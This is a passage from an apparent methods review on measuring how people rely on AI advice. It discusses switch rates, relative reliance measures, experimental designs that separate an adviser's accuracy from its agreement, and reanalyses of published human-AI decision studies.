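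Leaving out cases where the AI agrees with the participant also discards some real reliance. A participant who was 70% sure of "left" and becomes 81% sure when the AI agrees has used the advice, but none of the measures in the table would count this. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) went further and showed advice only when it differed from the participant's first decision, because ten students in a pre-study had never changed an answer that the model agreed with. Participants learned this rule, so when no advice appeared they could tell that the model agreed with them, and they could still come to trust it because it agreed.

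### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

A high switch rate is good if the advice is right and bad if it is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore split the disagreements in two:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI right

relative self-reliance = correct answers kept / cases where the person was right at first and the AI wrong

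Like the switch rate, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance require an initial judgment and leave out cases where that judgment matched the AI's advice. They also require an answer key. For the selective participant, relative AI reliance is 18/24, or 75%, and relative self-reliance is 11/14, or 79%.

Neither figure means much without the other. If a person switches equally often on good and bad advice, their two scores always add up to 100%, as they do for the first two participants (0 + 100 and 50 + 50). Only the amount above 100% indicates an ability to tell good advice from bad. For the selective participant, that amount is 54 points, the difference between switching on 75% of good advice and 21% of bad.

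Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of them. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. This means people switched on 30% of disagreements when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong, which is almost what random switching would produce. The researchers, however, took the 72% as a sign that people were good at spotting wrong advice. A second group saw the words that had influenced the AI most. Their relative AI reliance was 39% and their relative self-reliance was 69%, so the gap between their switching rates, or discrimination, was 8 points instead of 1 or 2. Average trust ratings were nearly the same in both groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale.

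Von Felten and colleagues used the same pair of measures in their study of cold, influenza and dengue. Each participant worked with two AI models, one trained on equal numbers of patients with each disease and one trained mostly on dengue cases. The researchers picked 30 correct and 30 incorrect predictions from each model, so both appeared equally accurate. With the balanced model the scores were 55% and 58%. With the unbalanced one they were 12% and 75%. Read alone, 75% suggests healthy independence. But the two scores add up to only 87%, because people gave up a quarter of their correct answers when the AI was wrong and took only an eighth of the corrections it offered when it was right. (With three diseases to choose from, some of the lost answers may have gone to a diagnosis that the AI had not suggested.)

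Explanations sometimes shift the two scores in opposite directions, which suggests that people are just switching more. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations listing important features, and to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points. But they changed how often people followed the advice by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, so the researchers warn against concluding that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. If the AI is right in most disagreements, switching more is enough to improve results, as it does for the participant who switches at random and gains 5 points of accuracy.

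### What remains after leaving out the matches

The cases in which a participant and an AI disagree depend on the AI and are not a random sample. The first AI is right in 24 of 38 disagreements, or 63%. The second, which agrees with the participant more often, is right in 15 of 20, or 75%. If the selective participant keeps accepting 75% of good advice and 21% of bad, their switch rate rises from 55% to 62%, though nothing about the participant has changed. Schemmer and colleagues' pair of measures avoids this particular problem because it treats good and bad advice separately.

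The pair does not correct for case difficulty. People and AI systems tend to agree on easy cases, so most disagreements are on hard ones. In the earlier example, where person and AI are each right on 90% of easy cases and 50% of an equal number of hard ones, hard cases make up 74% of the disagreements. If the AI then becomes perfect on the easy cases, that share rises to 83%. People are usually less sure on hard cases and switch to the AI's answer more often, so the switch rate can rise even if they trust the AI no more than before.

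Zhang and colleagues found that people who saw the AI's confidence switched to its answer more often when that confidence was high, as the researchers had hoped, but their final accuracy did not improve. When the AI was confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so they had few answers to switch. The cases where it was unsure were also harder for people, so their own answers were no better than the AI's.

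How often people switch to the AI's answer also depends on how much they trust themselves. In a study by He and colleagues, 249 people answered logic questions with advice from an AI that was right on two thirds of them. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI less. Their low switch rates may reflect overconfidence more than distrust of the AI.

Participants who know when they are guessing can even score well without ever considering whether the advice is sound. Suppose again that a participant is right on 90% of the cases that seem clear and 50% of those that feel like guesses, with 50 of each. If they keep every clear answer and take the AI's answer on every guess, they will accept 20 of the 24 corrections (83%) and keep 9 of the 14 correct answers that the AI contradicts (64%). Their final accuracy will be 85%, the same as the selective participant's. This is a sensible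 way to use an AI that is right 80% of the time. But if a worse AI replaced it, the participant would keep deferring on every guess until something else revealed the change.

### Showing advice at once or after a first answer

All the measures that leave out matches need a two-step design, in which people answer before they see the advice. In a one-step design, the advice appears with the question, so researchers can record only the final answer. They can still estimate average reliance by giving a randomly chosen group no advice. If that group's answers match the AI's on 62% of cases and the advised group's on 81%, the advice accounts for the extra 19 points, but researchers can't tell which answers it changed.

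Asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice may itself change how they use the advice. They may defend the answer they gave, and people who see the advice immediately may never form their own opinion. Both effects would lower reliance in two-step designs, and some experiments support this. Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Spillner and colleagues, found less over-reliance with two steps than when people saw the advice and an explanation in one step. A study of veterinary radiologists found less final agreement with the AI when the radiologists answered first.

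Spillner and colleagues found the opposite. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a student support office and to predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong for four of the 15 students. About half the participants saw the advice immediately, and the others made their own prediction first. Some people in each group also saw an explanation. Nobody learned during the task whether their answers were correct.

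The odds of following wrong advice were about 1.6 times as high in the two-step group as in the one-step group (p = .001). The two-step group's final agreement was also slightly higher, though this could be chance (p = .06). Neither design led to higher trust ratings overall. Average trust out of 5 was 3.34 in the two-step group and 3.09 in the one-step group with explanations, and 3.20 and 3.25 without them.

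Spillner and colleagues' measure of over-reliance also counts people who would have made the AI's mistake anyway. This probably does not explain the difference between the groups, because the researchers assigned people at random and everyone saw the same students. A bigger weakness is that the result rests on only four wrong recommendations. The researchers suggest that people who had already thought about a case were more open to a second opinion. Some participants may also have taken the request for a second answer as a hint that their first was wrong.

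Because these results are so mixed, a switch rate from a two-step experiment is a poor guide to what people will do with a product that shows its advice immediately. Spillner and colleagues recommend testing a system in the workflow people will use. Chatbot users may have no first answer to collect. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) points out that people often turn to a chatbot as their main source of information, before they have decided anything.

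### Relying the wrong amount and relying on the wrong cases

The participant who switches at random ends with 25 wrong answers, 13 that match wrong advice and 12 where they rejected correct advice. By the usual count, this person over-relies slightly more than they under-rely. But following the AI every time would have made them more accurate, which suggests that they under-rely. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo et al.) describes the same contradiction in published studies and offers a way to resolve it.

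Their measure of reliance counts only cases where the AI's answer differs from the person's own, so in a two-choice task it is the switch rate. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and always picks the answer more likely to be right.

Suppose the ideal decision-maker can sort the 38 disagreements into two groups of 19. The AI is right on 18 cases in the first group and 6 in the second. The best policy is to follow the AI throughout the first group and the person throughout the second. This gets 18 + 13 = 31 disagreements right, for an overall accuracy of 87%. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 50%, because the policy follows the AI on 19 of the 38 disagreements.

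To find out why a real person falls short of 87%, Guo and colleagues calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would do if it had to switch as often as that person. Any drop from 87% to this score is *reliance loss*, the accuracy lost by relying on the AI too much or too little. The gap between this score and the person's actual accuracy is *discrimination loss*, the accuracy lost by following the AI on the wrong cases.

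| | Never switches | Switches at random | Switches selectively | Always follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy at that switch rate | 70% | 87% | 86.3% | 80% |
| Actual accuracy | 70% | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Reliance loss (points) | 17 | 0 | 0.7 | 7 |
| Discrimination loss (points) | 0 | 12 | 1.3 | 0 |

The random switcher relies on the AI exactly the right amount, but in the wrong cases. Telling this person to trust the AI more, or less, would not fix the problem.

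Guo and colleagues express both losses as a share of the gain that a perfect combination of person and AI could achieve over the better of the two working alone. Here that gain is 7 points, from 80% to 87%. If the share is large, people could have benefited a lot from working with the AI but did not. If the possible gain was tiny, the experiment can't show much about how well people combine the AI's judgment with their own.

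Guo and colleagues found very little room for people to improve on the AI in an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews by Lai and Tan, where the AI was far more accurate than the participants. They also reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who gave people AI help with questions from a law school admission test. Explanations had not improved results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people relied on it more than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

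The size of these losses depends on how much the ideal decision-maker can know. When every case is a different text, researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right on similar cases. Guo and colleagues' main analysis treats the outcomes in the data as if they had been predictable, which gives an upper limit on the ideal score. In the 100-case example, perfect foresight would raise the ideal score from 87% to 94% and the selective participant's total loss from 2 points to 9. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more cautious method that groups similar cases and reached the same conclusions.

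### A correlation between trust and final agreement

Researchers sometimes collect a first answer but leave it out of the analysis. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to set the radiation dose for the rest of a patient's treatment. Nine clinicians assessed eight lung cancer patients each, and eight assessed nine liver cancer patients each. For each patient, the clinician chose a dose, saw the AI's recommended dose, chose again, and rated their trust in that recommendation from 0 to 5.

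The researchers measured agreement by how close the final dose was to the AI's. Agreement's correlation with trust was 0.59 for lung cancer and 0.70 for liver cancer. They had expected a correlation if the AI was influencing clinicians, and clinicians did change about half of their doses after seeing its advice. But the correlation could arise without influence. Suppose the AI recommends 2.4 units of radiation per session. One clinician had already chosen 2.4 and another had chosen 2.0. Both keep their doses, and they rate their trust in the recommendation 5 and 2 respectively. The clinician who agrees with the AI reports more trust, though neither has relied on it.

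Trust may also have led clinicians to move towards the AI's dose, or they may have moved towards it first and then rated their trust higher to justify the change. Some patients may have had an obvious best dose, which clinicians and the AI both chose and which clinicians found easy to trust. Differences between clinicians could contribute too, since each one supplied eight or nine data points.

Two of the lung cancer clinicians never changed a dose, so their final agreement with the AI was the same as their initial agreement. Excluding them raises the lung cancer correlation from 0.59 to 0.69. One would expect this rise if part of the correlation comes from clinicians who trusted the advice and moved towards it, but two people are too few to establish that.

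Niraula and colleagues also found that clinicians changed their dose more when the AI's recommendation was further from their first choice, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.60. These correlations are better evidence of influence because they take the first dose into account. They still overstate the influence somewhat, because both quantities are differences from that same first dose. A clinician who chose an unusually high dose and then reconsidered would lower it, probably towards the AI's recommendation, even without having seen that recommendation.

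The clinicians' first doses would allow a more direct test. If trust correlates as strongly with how close the first dose was to the AI's as it does with final agreement, initial agreement could account for the whole correlation. If clinicians who trusted the AI more moved closer to its dose than others who started equally far from it, that would be evidence that trust and reliance are linked, but it would not show which caused the other.

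## Designs that set accuracy and agreement separately

To find out whether accuracy or agreement makes people trust an adviser, researchers need advisers who differ in one but not the other. Such advisers rarely occur by chance, but software can create them in a two-choice task. After the participant makes an initial judgment, the software sets whether the adviser agrees, based on whether that judgment was correct.

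### A recipe for building an adviser

The researcher begins by fixing the participant's accuracy, *a*. Pescetelli and Yeung used a staircase, which makes the dots task harder after two right answers in a row and easier after each wrong one. The difficulty settles where the participant has an even chance of getting two in a row right, so *a*² = 0.5 and *a* is about 0.71.

The researcher then needs two probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that the adviser agrees when the participant is right, and *q* the chance that it agrees when the participant is wrong. The adviser is correct when it agrees with a right answer or disagrees with a wrong one, so its accuracy *b* and agreement rate *g* are:

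*b* = *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

*g* = *ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*

Adding the two equations gives *p*, and subtracting them gives *q*:

*p* = (*b* + *g* − (1 − *a*)) / 2*a*

*q* = 1/2 + (*g* − *b*) / 2(1 − *a*)

Suppose the participant is right on 70% of trials, and the researcher wants an adviser who is right on 80% but agrees with the participant on only 60%. The adviser should then agree with right answers at a rate of *p* = 1.1/1.4, or 0.786, and with wrong answers at a rate of *q* = 0.5 − 0.2/0.6, or 0.167. In ten trials, the participant gives 7 right answers and 3 wrong ones, and the adviser agrees on average with 5.5 of the right answers and 0.5 of the wrong ones, or 6 in total. The adviser is correct on 8 trials, the 5.5 where it agrees with a right answer and the 2.5 where it disagrees with a wrong one.

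Some combinations of accuracy and agreement rate are impossible. When the participant is right, an adviser who agrees is also correct, so the trial counts toward both accuracy and agreement or toward neither. The two rates can differ only because of trials on which the participant is wrong, so they differ by at most 1 − *a*, the participant's error rate. The formula for *q* gives the same limit, because *q* must lie between 0 and 1. The formula for *p* also limits the sum of accuracy and agreement rate to at most 1 + *a*.

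| Participant's accuracy | Largest gap between the two rates | Possible agreement rates for an 80% accurate adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 points | 40% to 80% |
| 70% | 30 points | 50% to 90% |
| 80% | 20 points | 60% to 100% |
| 90% | 10 points | 70% to 90% |
| 95% | 5 points | 75% to 85% |

The more skilled the participants, the less a researcher can vary an adviser's rate of agreement with them independently of its accuracy. If professionals are right on 95% of cases, two equally accurate advisers can differ by at most 10 points in how often they agree with them. A study of experts therefore has to use cases that experts often get wrong, but not cases so hard that they are guessing, because people who are guessing learn nothing from agreement. Participants who are right on 70% of cases can still learn a little from it, and the two advisers' agreement rates can differ by 20 points.

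The recipe also depends on the staircase keeping participants' accuracy at its target. If a participant is instead right on 80% of trials, the adviser in the example will still be correct on about 80% but will agree with the participant on 66% instead of 60%. In the experiment that used this adviser, Pescetelli and Yeung dropped each participant's first two blocks to give the difficulty time to settle.

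### Pescetelli and Yeung's three experiments

All three experiments used the dots task, with feedback for one group and none for the other. Pescetelli and Yeung combined four ratings of each adviser into one score. They first subtracted the rating each adviser received before giving any advice, in case some faces looked more competent.

They also measured influence, or how far the advice moved people along the confidence scale. They calculated it as the average change after agreement minus the average change after disagreement. If someone becomes one step surer when an adviser agrees and two steps less sure when it disagrees, the adviser's influence is 3. Unlike the switch rate, this measure includes the effect of advice that agrees with the person. Agreeing more often doesn't by itself raise an adviser's score, because the two averages count equally.

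In Experiment 1, 46 people completed 500 trials with four advisers. Two were right on 80% of trials and two on 60%. One adviser in each pair was calibrated, meaning it was always right when it said "I'm sure" and made all its mistakes when it said "I think". The other was no more accurate when it sounded sure. Participants rated the more accurate advisers (p = .003) and the calibrated ones (p = .001) higher, and were also more influenced by them. Feedback made no detectable difference. In the group without feedback, the effects on ratings were just short of conventional significance (p = .07 for accuracy and .05 for calibration), but the effects on influence were significant.

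The advisers' mistakes were independent of the participants', so agreement could explain all of this. Even calibration affects agreement, since the calibrated 60% adviser would agree with a typical participant on 70% of the trials where it was sure and 38% of those where it was not. Experiment 1 therefore shows that people can learn about advisers without feedback, but not whether they can learn anything they couldn't infer from agreement.

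Experiment 2 set the advisers' accuracy and agreement separately. Another 46 people, 23 in each group, met four advisers built with the recipe. Participants had a 70% chance of being right before the adviser spoke. The last two columns below, calculated with Bayes' rule, show their chance of being right afterwards.

| Adviser | Agrees when participant is right | Agrees when participant is wrong | Accuracy | Agreement rate | Participant right, after agreement | Participant right, after disagreement |
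|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, agrees often | 6.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 80% | 80% | 81% | 25% |
| Accurate, agrees less | 5.5 of 7 | 0.5 of 3 | 80% | 60% | 92% | 38% |
| Inaccurate, agrees often | 5.5 of 7 | 2.5 of 3 | 60% | 80% | 69% | 75% |
| Inaccurate, agrees less | 4.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 60% | 60% | 75% | 63% |

The inaccurate, high-agreement adviser agrees with 83% of the participant's wrong answers and 79% of the right ones, so its agreement should make the participant slightly less confident and its disagreement slightly more confident. Pescetelli and Yeung calculated that this adviser provides the least information on average (0.01), while the accurate, low-agreement adviser provides the most (0.13).

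The results table gives effect sizes (generalised eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in scores that each factor accounts for).

| | Ratings: effect of accuracy | Ratings: effect of agreement | Influence: effect of accuracy | Influence: effect of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 0.20 (p < .001) | 0.06 (p = .02) | 0.06 (p = .001) | 0.01 (p = .02) |
| Without feedback | None detected | 0.18 (p < .001) | 0.02 (p = .05) | 0.06 (p = .007) |

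Without feedback, advisers' ratings rose with agreement but not with accuracy, while their influence on participants' answers rose with both. With feedback, accuracy had the larger effect, but agreement still raised ratings and influence, even though participants could have learned from the feedback that agreeing advisers were no more accurate than the others. Liking may explain part of agreement's effect on ratings, because one of the four ratings was of the adviser's likeability. It would not directly explain why agreeing advisers also had more influence.

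Feedback increased the effect of accuracy on ratings (p = .005). It did not detectably reduce the effect of agreement on ratings (p = .17) or change the effect of accuracy or agreement on influence. The experiment therefore does not establish that feedback makes people stop relying on agreement.

The small effect of accuracy on influence without feedback has two possible explanations. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people give more weight to agreement when they feel sure. Accurate advisers agree mostly with right answers, which people tend to feel surer of, so these advisers gain more trust from the same number of agreements. The other explanation is that accurate advisers disagreed mainly when participants were wrong and probably unsure, and people might have moved further on those trials whoever was advising them. This cannot explain everything, because accurate advisers also had more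 influence when they agreed, even though fewer of their agreements fell on participants' mistakes. However, that analysis pooled the groups with and without feedback, so the group with feedback may account for much of the effect.

Experiment 3 tested the role of confidence directly, with 25 people who got feedback and 23 who did not. All three advisers were right on 70% of trials and agreed with participants on 58%, but they differed in when they agreed. The "bias-sharing" adviser agreed with 80% of the right answers people felt surest of and 60% of those they felt least sure of. For the "anti-bias" adviser, these figures were reversed. The unbiased adviser agreed with 70% of right answers at every level of confidence. People who only count agreements, or only count correct advice, should find all three equally good, while those who give more weight to agreement with answers they feel sure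 of should prefer the bias-sharing adviser.

The group without feedback rated the bias-sharing adviser highest, and its advice influenced them most, even on trials where it disagreed with them. The evidence is clear only for the comparison with the unbiased adviser (p = .005 for ratings and .007 for influence). Against the anti-bias adviser, p was .07 for both. These were one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. The anti-bias adviser also scored slightly above the unbiased one, which no one had predicted.

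With feedback, the order reversed. People rated the anti-bias adviser highest and the bias-sharing adviser lowest (p = .004 for the difference between them). This makes sense if people value advice for being useful as well as correct, because a second opinion helps most when they are unsure.

The advisers in Experiment 3 were not perfectly matched on accuracy and agreement. People are right more often when they feel sure, so the bias-sharing adviser's 80% applied to more trials than its 60%. If participants were right on 60%, 70% and 80% of trials at low, middle and high confidence, this adviser's agreement and accuracy rates would each be about one percentage point higher than the anti-bias adviser's. Differences that small are unlikely to matter, and they cannot explain why feedback reversed the order.

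The small groups are a more serious weakness. With 23 people, a comparison between two advisers has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.6 standard deviations.

### Other designs

Researchers have found several other ways to keep accuracy and agreement apart, each of which holds something different constant.

| Design | The same for every adviser | What differs |
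|---|---|---|
| Programmed agreement | Accuracy or agreement rate | The other rate |
| Agreement programmed by confidence | Both rates | How sure people are when the adviser agrees |
| Selected questions | Agreement rate | Accuracy |
| Matching the majority | The questions | Agreement with most people's answers |
| Switching between two models | The models' overall accuracy | Agreement on hard cases |
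| Random shifts | The adviser's average record | The advice on each question |

The second design also allows a cleaner measure of influence. In Experiment 3, all three advisers behaved identically on the middle 40% of trials ranked by confidence. If one adviser moves people further on those trials, the difference must come from what people learned about it on the other trials. Comparing only the middle trials also controls for people's tendency to move further when they are unsure.

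In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. For the first four conversations with an AI adviser, the researchers chose the questions behind each participant's two most confident right answers and two most confident wrong answers. The helpful adviser was always correct, so it agreed with the two right answers. The unhelpful adviser was always wrong, so it agreed with the two wrong answers. A mixed adviser also agreed with two of the four. Every adviser therefore had an agreement rate of 50%, and participants were about equally confident throughout, at 91% on average. Anyone who could tell the advisers apart must have used feedback or something in the conversation, because agreement was no guide even when weighted by confidence.

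In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's initial answer. For half the participants that answer was right, so if they adopted the advice, neither accuracy nor agreement could be the reason. Their earlier experience with the adviser or the argument itself may have persuaded them. Some people would also change an unsure answer without much persuasion, so the researchers compared the rate of switching with a chance rate of (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the participant's confidence from 0 to 1. In the first experiment this chance rate was 40%, because participants had felt unsure about the last question.

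Selecting questions in this way makes the study less realistic. People who are 91% sure and right half the time are severely overconfident, and even a perfect adviser has to contradict them on half the questions. Few people would experience this with a good adviser in ordinary life.

This method requires software that responds to each participant's answers. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, avoided this by predicting those answers. In a pilot study, 315 people judged speed dates from a set of 214, saying whether one person would want to see the other again. Lu and Yin then chose 20 dates on which people felt confident and at least 80% gave the same answer. They built three models that matched the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of these dates, and measured how much participants relied on the models when judging ten further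 dates. Everyone judged the same dates in the same order, so difficulty could not explain differences between the groups that saw different models. People relied more on models that had agreed with them more, as long as they had no information about the models' performance.

This method controls agreement only approximately. If exactly 80% of participants share the majority's answer on each date, the three models will agree with the average participant on 44%, 62% and 80% of dates, a range of 36 percentage points instead of the intended 60. The researchers also needed dates that most people judged wrongly, because a model that always matches the majority is exactly as accurate as the majority. If they had used only easy dates, the model that agreed more would also have been more accurate.

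Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, varied agreement using real models. They trained two models to predict whether a defendant would be arrested again within three years. Each was right on 66% of cases, but they gave opposite predictions on 34 of the cases available for the study. In the first phase, each participant judged ten of these hard cases and five easy ones. After the participant answered a hard case, the software chose which model's prediction to show, so that the predictions matched the participant's answers on nine, five or one of the ten. The researchers could truthfully say that every prediction came from a well-calibrated model.

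This works because people were right on 45% of the hard cases, which is close to guessing. A tool that agrees with them on 90%, 50% or 10% of these cases, whether or not they are right, will be correct on about 46%, 50% or 54%, so its accuracy hardly changes. If people had been right on 70% of the hard cases, the same procedure would have produced accuracies of 66%, 50% and 34%, and the tool that agreed most often would have been by far the most accurate.

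Across 493 participants, agreement in the first phase had almost no effect on how often people's answers matched the tool's in the second. People whose answers the tool had matched more often became more confident in their predictions, but only if they had received no feedback. The contrast with Lu and Yin's results would fit with people learning mainly from agreement on answers they feel sure of. But Fogliato and colleagues' participants rated their certainty at 3.5 out of 5 on hard cases and 3.9 on easy ones, so they did not feel as if they were guessing. The studies also differed in other ways. For example, Lu and Yin showed only a yes or no prediction, while Fogliato and colleagues also showed a probability.

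Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, changed the advice at random. They recruited over 1,100 people for tasks such as identifying the period of a painting or spotting sarcasm. Participants marked their answers on a sliding scale between two options, saw advice on the same scale, and answered again without feedback. The advice was the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, labelled as coming from either an AI or people. On a quarter of questions, the software moved the advice towards the correct answer by 20% of the scale, and on another quarter it moved the advice away from the correct answer by the same amount.

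Suppose a painting is Baroque and the earlier participants' average lies 60% of the way towards "Baroque". Some people will see advice at 80%, some at 60%, and some at 40%, which is on the wrong side. The advice each person sees is chosen at random, so comparing their final answers shows how much the advice matters, however hard the painting is. Vodrahalli and colleagues added the shifts to make the advice more varied and less accurate, but they can also help to separate accuracy from agreement. Shifting the advice towards the truth moves it closer to the opinion of people who first answered "Baroque" and further from the opinion of those who first chose the other period. If the shift has the same effect in both groups, agreement cannot be responsible for it.

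Their main analysis did include a separate term for whether the advice favoured the participant's first answer. When it did, the odds that a participant would adjust the answer at all were about a fifth of what they were otherwise, partly because people who are already certain cannot become more certain. All participants faced the same probabilities of a helpful or harmful shift, so the study can measure how people respond to a single piece of advice, but not how they come to trust one adviser more than another.

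### Where these designs fail

The answers of an adviser built with the recipe depend on what the participant said and on chance, so its mistakes are unrelated to what was on the screen. Real systems tend to fail for reasons that users can sometimes notice, such as a blurred image or an unusual patient, and they make most of their mistakes on hard cases. A programmed adviser can be wrong about a case that is obvious to everyone, and one such mistake might reduce trust in it more than many disagreements on difficult cases. The staircase mostly hides this problem because it keeps the trials about equally hard. In a task that varies in difficulty, researchers would have to program *p* and *q* separately for easy and hard cases.

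Programs that respond to confidence also need participants whose confidence varies. Jaquiery and Yeung extended the dots task to the choice of advisers, and excluded 52 people because their confidence ratings were too bunched or lopsided to generate the advice. These people could learn least from their own confidence, so results from the rest may exaggerate how well people manage without feedback.

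Any design that sets an adviser's accuracy needs an answer key. To set agreement separately, the software needs the key during the experiment, because it has to mark each initial judgment right or wrong before the adviser responds. This is easy when participants judge dots. It is harder when they predict arrests, because the outcome takes years to learn and arrests are an imperfect record of who reoffends. On questions that nobody can settle, researchers can still control how often an adviser agrees, but they cannot say how accurate it is.

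Researchers who study a particular AI system usually cannot control which mistakes it makes. Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated their experiment with 37 dermatologists and a model trained to recognise skin lesions that need a biopsy. The model was right on 83% of cases and the dermatologists, working alone, on about 68%. At these error rates, the recipe would allow accuracy and agreement to differ by up to 32 points, but a single model gives only one combination of the two.

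Choosing the cases gives researchers some control. Von Felten and colleagues matched the accuracy of their two diagnostic models this way. To match agreement too, they would have needed to know or predict how participants would diagnose each patient. Selected cases are also less typical of those the system will handle in use.

Researchers can also control exactly when a language model is wrong, while still letting it converse freely, by telling it which answer to defend. In the experiment with selected questions, the AI advisers were all GPT-4.5, instructed in this way. But a model told to argue for a falsehood may sound different from one that is simply mistaken, and the researchers also told GPT-4.5 to be as persuasive as possible. The results may therefore overstate how convincing ordinary errors are.

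### What existing data can show

Reanalysing published data is cheaper than running new experiments and lets researchers study real systems and experts. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They wanted to compare AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. This required knowing how people respond when an AI contradicts them.

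In six of the datasets, the same people had judged the same cases with and without the AI. Berger and colleagues could simply count how often each person gave up an answer that the AI disputed. In the other four, one group had worked alone and another with advice, so the researchers had to infer the rate for each case:

acceptance rate = (disagreement without advice − disagreement with advice) / disagreement without advice

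If 38% of the unadvised group disagree with the AI about a case and 19% of the advised group do, the estimated acceptance rate is 50%. This assumes that the advised group would otherwise have answered like the unadvised group, and that nobody abandons an answer the AI supports. Random assignment justifies the first assumption on average but not for every case. In the data on fake hotel reviews, only five people judged each review without help, so one unusual person could shift the unadvised disagreement rate for a review by 20 percentage points.

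Chance can also make the estimated rate negative. Berger and colleagues set negative rates to zero, which raises the average because it reduces underestimates but leaves overestimates unchanged. They also used zero when everyone in the unadvised group agreed with the AI, which lowers the average because it counts cases with no disagreement as refusals of the advice. The two effects may partly offset each other, but measuring by how much would require the participants' first answers.

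Across the ten datasets, people accepted the AI's answer in 34% of disagreements when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. *p* and *q* can also be roughly calculated from the averages. The AI was right on 77% of all cases. It disagreed with the person on 34% of cases, and was right on 21% and wrong on 13%. So both were right on 56% of cases and both wrong on 10%, and people on their own were right about 69% of the time. The AI agreed with about 81% of their right answers and 32% of their wrong ones. The agreement rate was 66%, compared with the 60% expected if the AI's mistakes were independent of people's. Some of this excess probably comes from pooling easy tasks with hard ones.

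In the two colonoscopy datasets, doctors diagnosed 504 lesions alone and then again with AI advice at least two weeks later. Some would have changed their diagnosis in that time even without advice. If their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, such a change can look like acceptance of the advice.

A reanalysis also can't show how people would have treated an equally accurate AI that agreed with them less, unless the original experiment included one. By luck, the same AI will agree with some participants more often than others, so a researcher could check whether those participants later relied on it more. Over 50 cases with an agreement rate of 62%, luck gives participants' agreement rates a standard deviation of about 7 points, compared with the 20-point difference that Pescetelli and Yeung programmed. Skill also affects how often a participant and the AI agree, but the researcher can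 adjust for each person's accuracy if there is an answer key. Some people may also reason as the AI does and trust it because its explanations make sense to them, which is much harder to adjust for.

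## How people weigh and choose advisers who agree with them

Agreement affects how people use a single piece of advice and whom they come to trust. Psychologists first studied single pieces of advice, mostly on numerical questions, where advice can be near a person's estimate or far from it. Later experiments let people choose their advisers.

### How much weight people give to advice

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured the weight people gave to advice in three studies and what they would pay for it in a fourth. People gave advice less weight than their own opinion, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. Advisers gained a reputation quickly, but could lose a good one more easily than earn it.

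Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to estimate the years of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw each question again, with their own estimate and one from another student, and gave a final answer. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average, and never learned the correct dates.

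On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it, the 30 students gave advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of them averaged below 0.5. The students' own estimates were off by 56 years on average and the advisers' by 50, so there was little reason to favour either. Yaniv calculated that the best possible weights would have averaged 0.44.

This underweighting made the students only slightly less accurate. Using the advice as they did cut their average error from 56 years to 45, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have cut it only to about 43. People also underweight statistical advice. Yaniv cites a forecasting experiment in which participants gave their own forecasts about twice the weight of a statistical one.

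### Why people underweight advice

Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. The more knowledgeable half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20 and the other half 0.33, which fits this explanation because people who know more can think of more evidence for their own answer. Yaniv doubts that people were trying to stay consistent, because they worked in private, earned money for accuracy and did not have to justify their answers.

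Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, describe evidence against this and other explanations. Soll and Mannes found that people favoured their first estimate just as strongly when they could no longer see the information they had based it on. People also overrated their own ability compared with their advisers', but adjusting for this did not eliminate the underweighting of advice. Anchoring, the pull of a number someone already has in mind, usually fades quickly, but people underweight advice even after several intervening tasks.

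Trouche and colleagues then tested whether people favour their own estimates because they remember the reasons for them. Participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw each answer again beside another person's and could revise it. On two questions in the second experiment, the software misattributed the answers. Suppose someone had guessed 82 years for Japan and 68 for Russia. On the Japan question, the screen showed 68 as their own earlier answer and 82 as the other person's. If people favour their own estimates because they remember the reasons for them, this person should have moved most of the way to 82. But participants who did not notice the change gave the supposed advice an average weight of only 0.26, compared with 0.20 on ordinary questions. In this example, a weight of 0.26 means a final answer of about 72.

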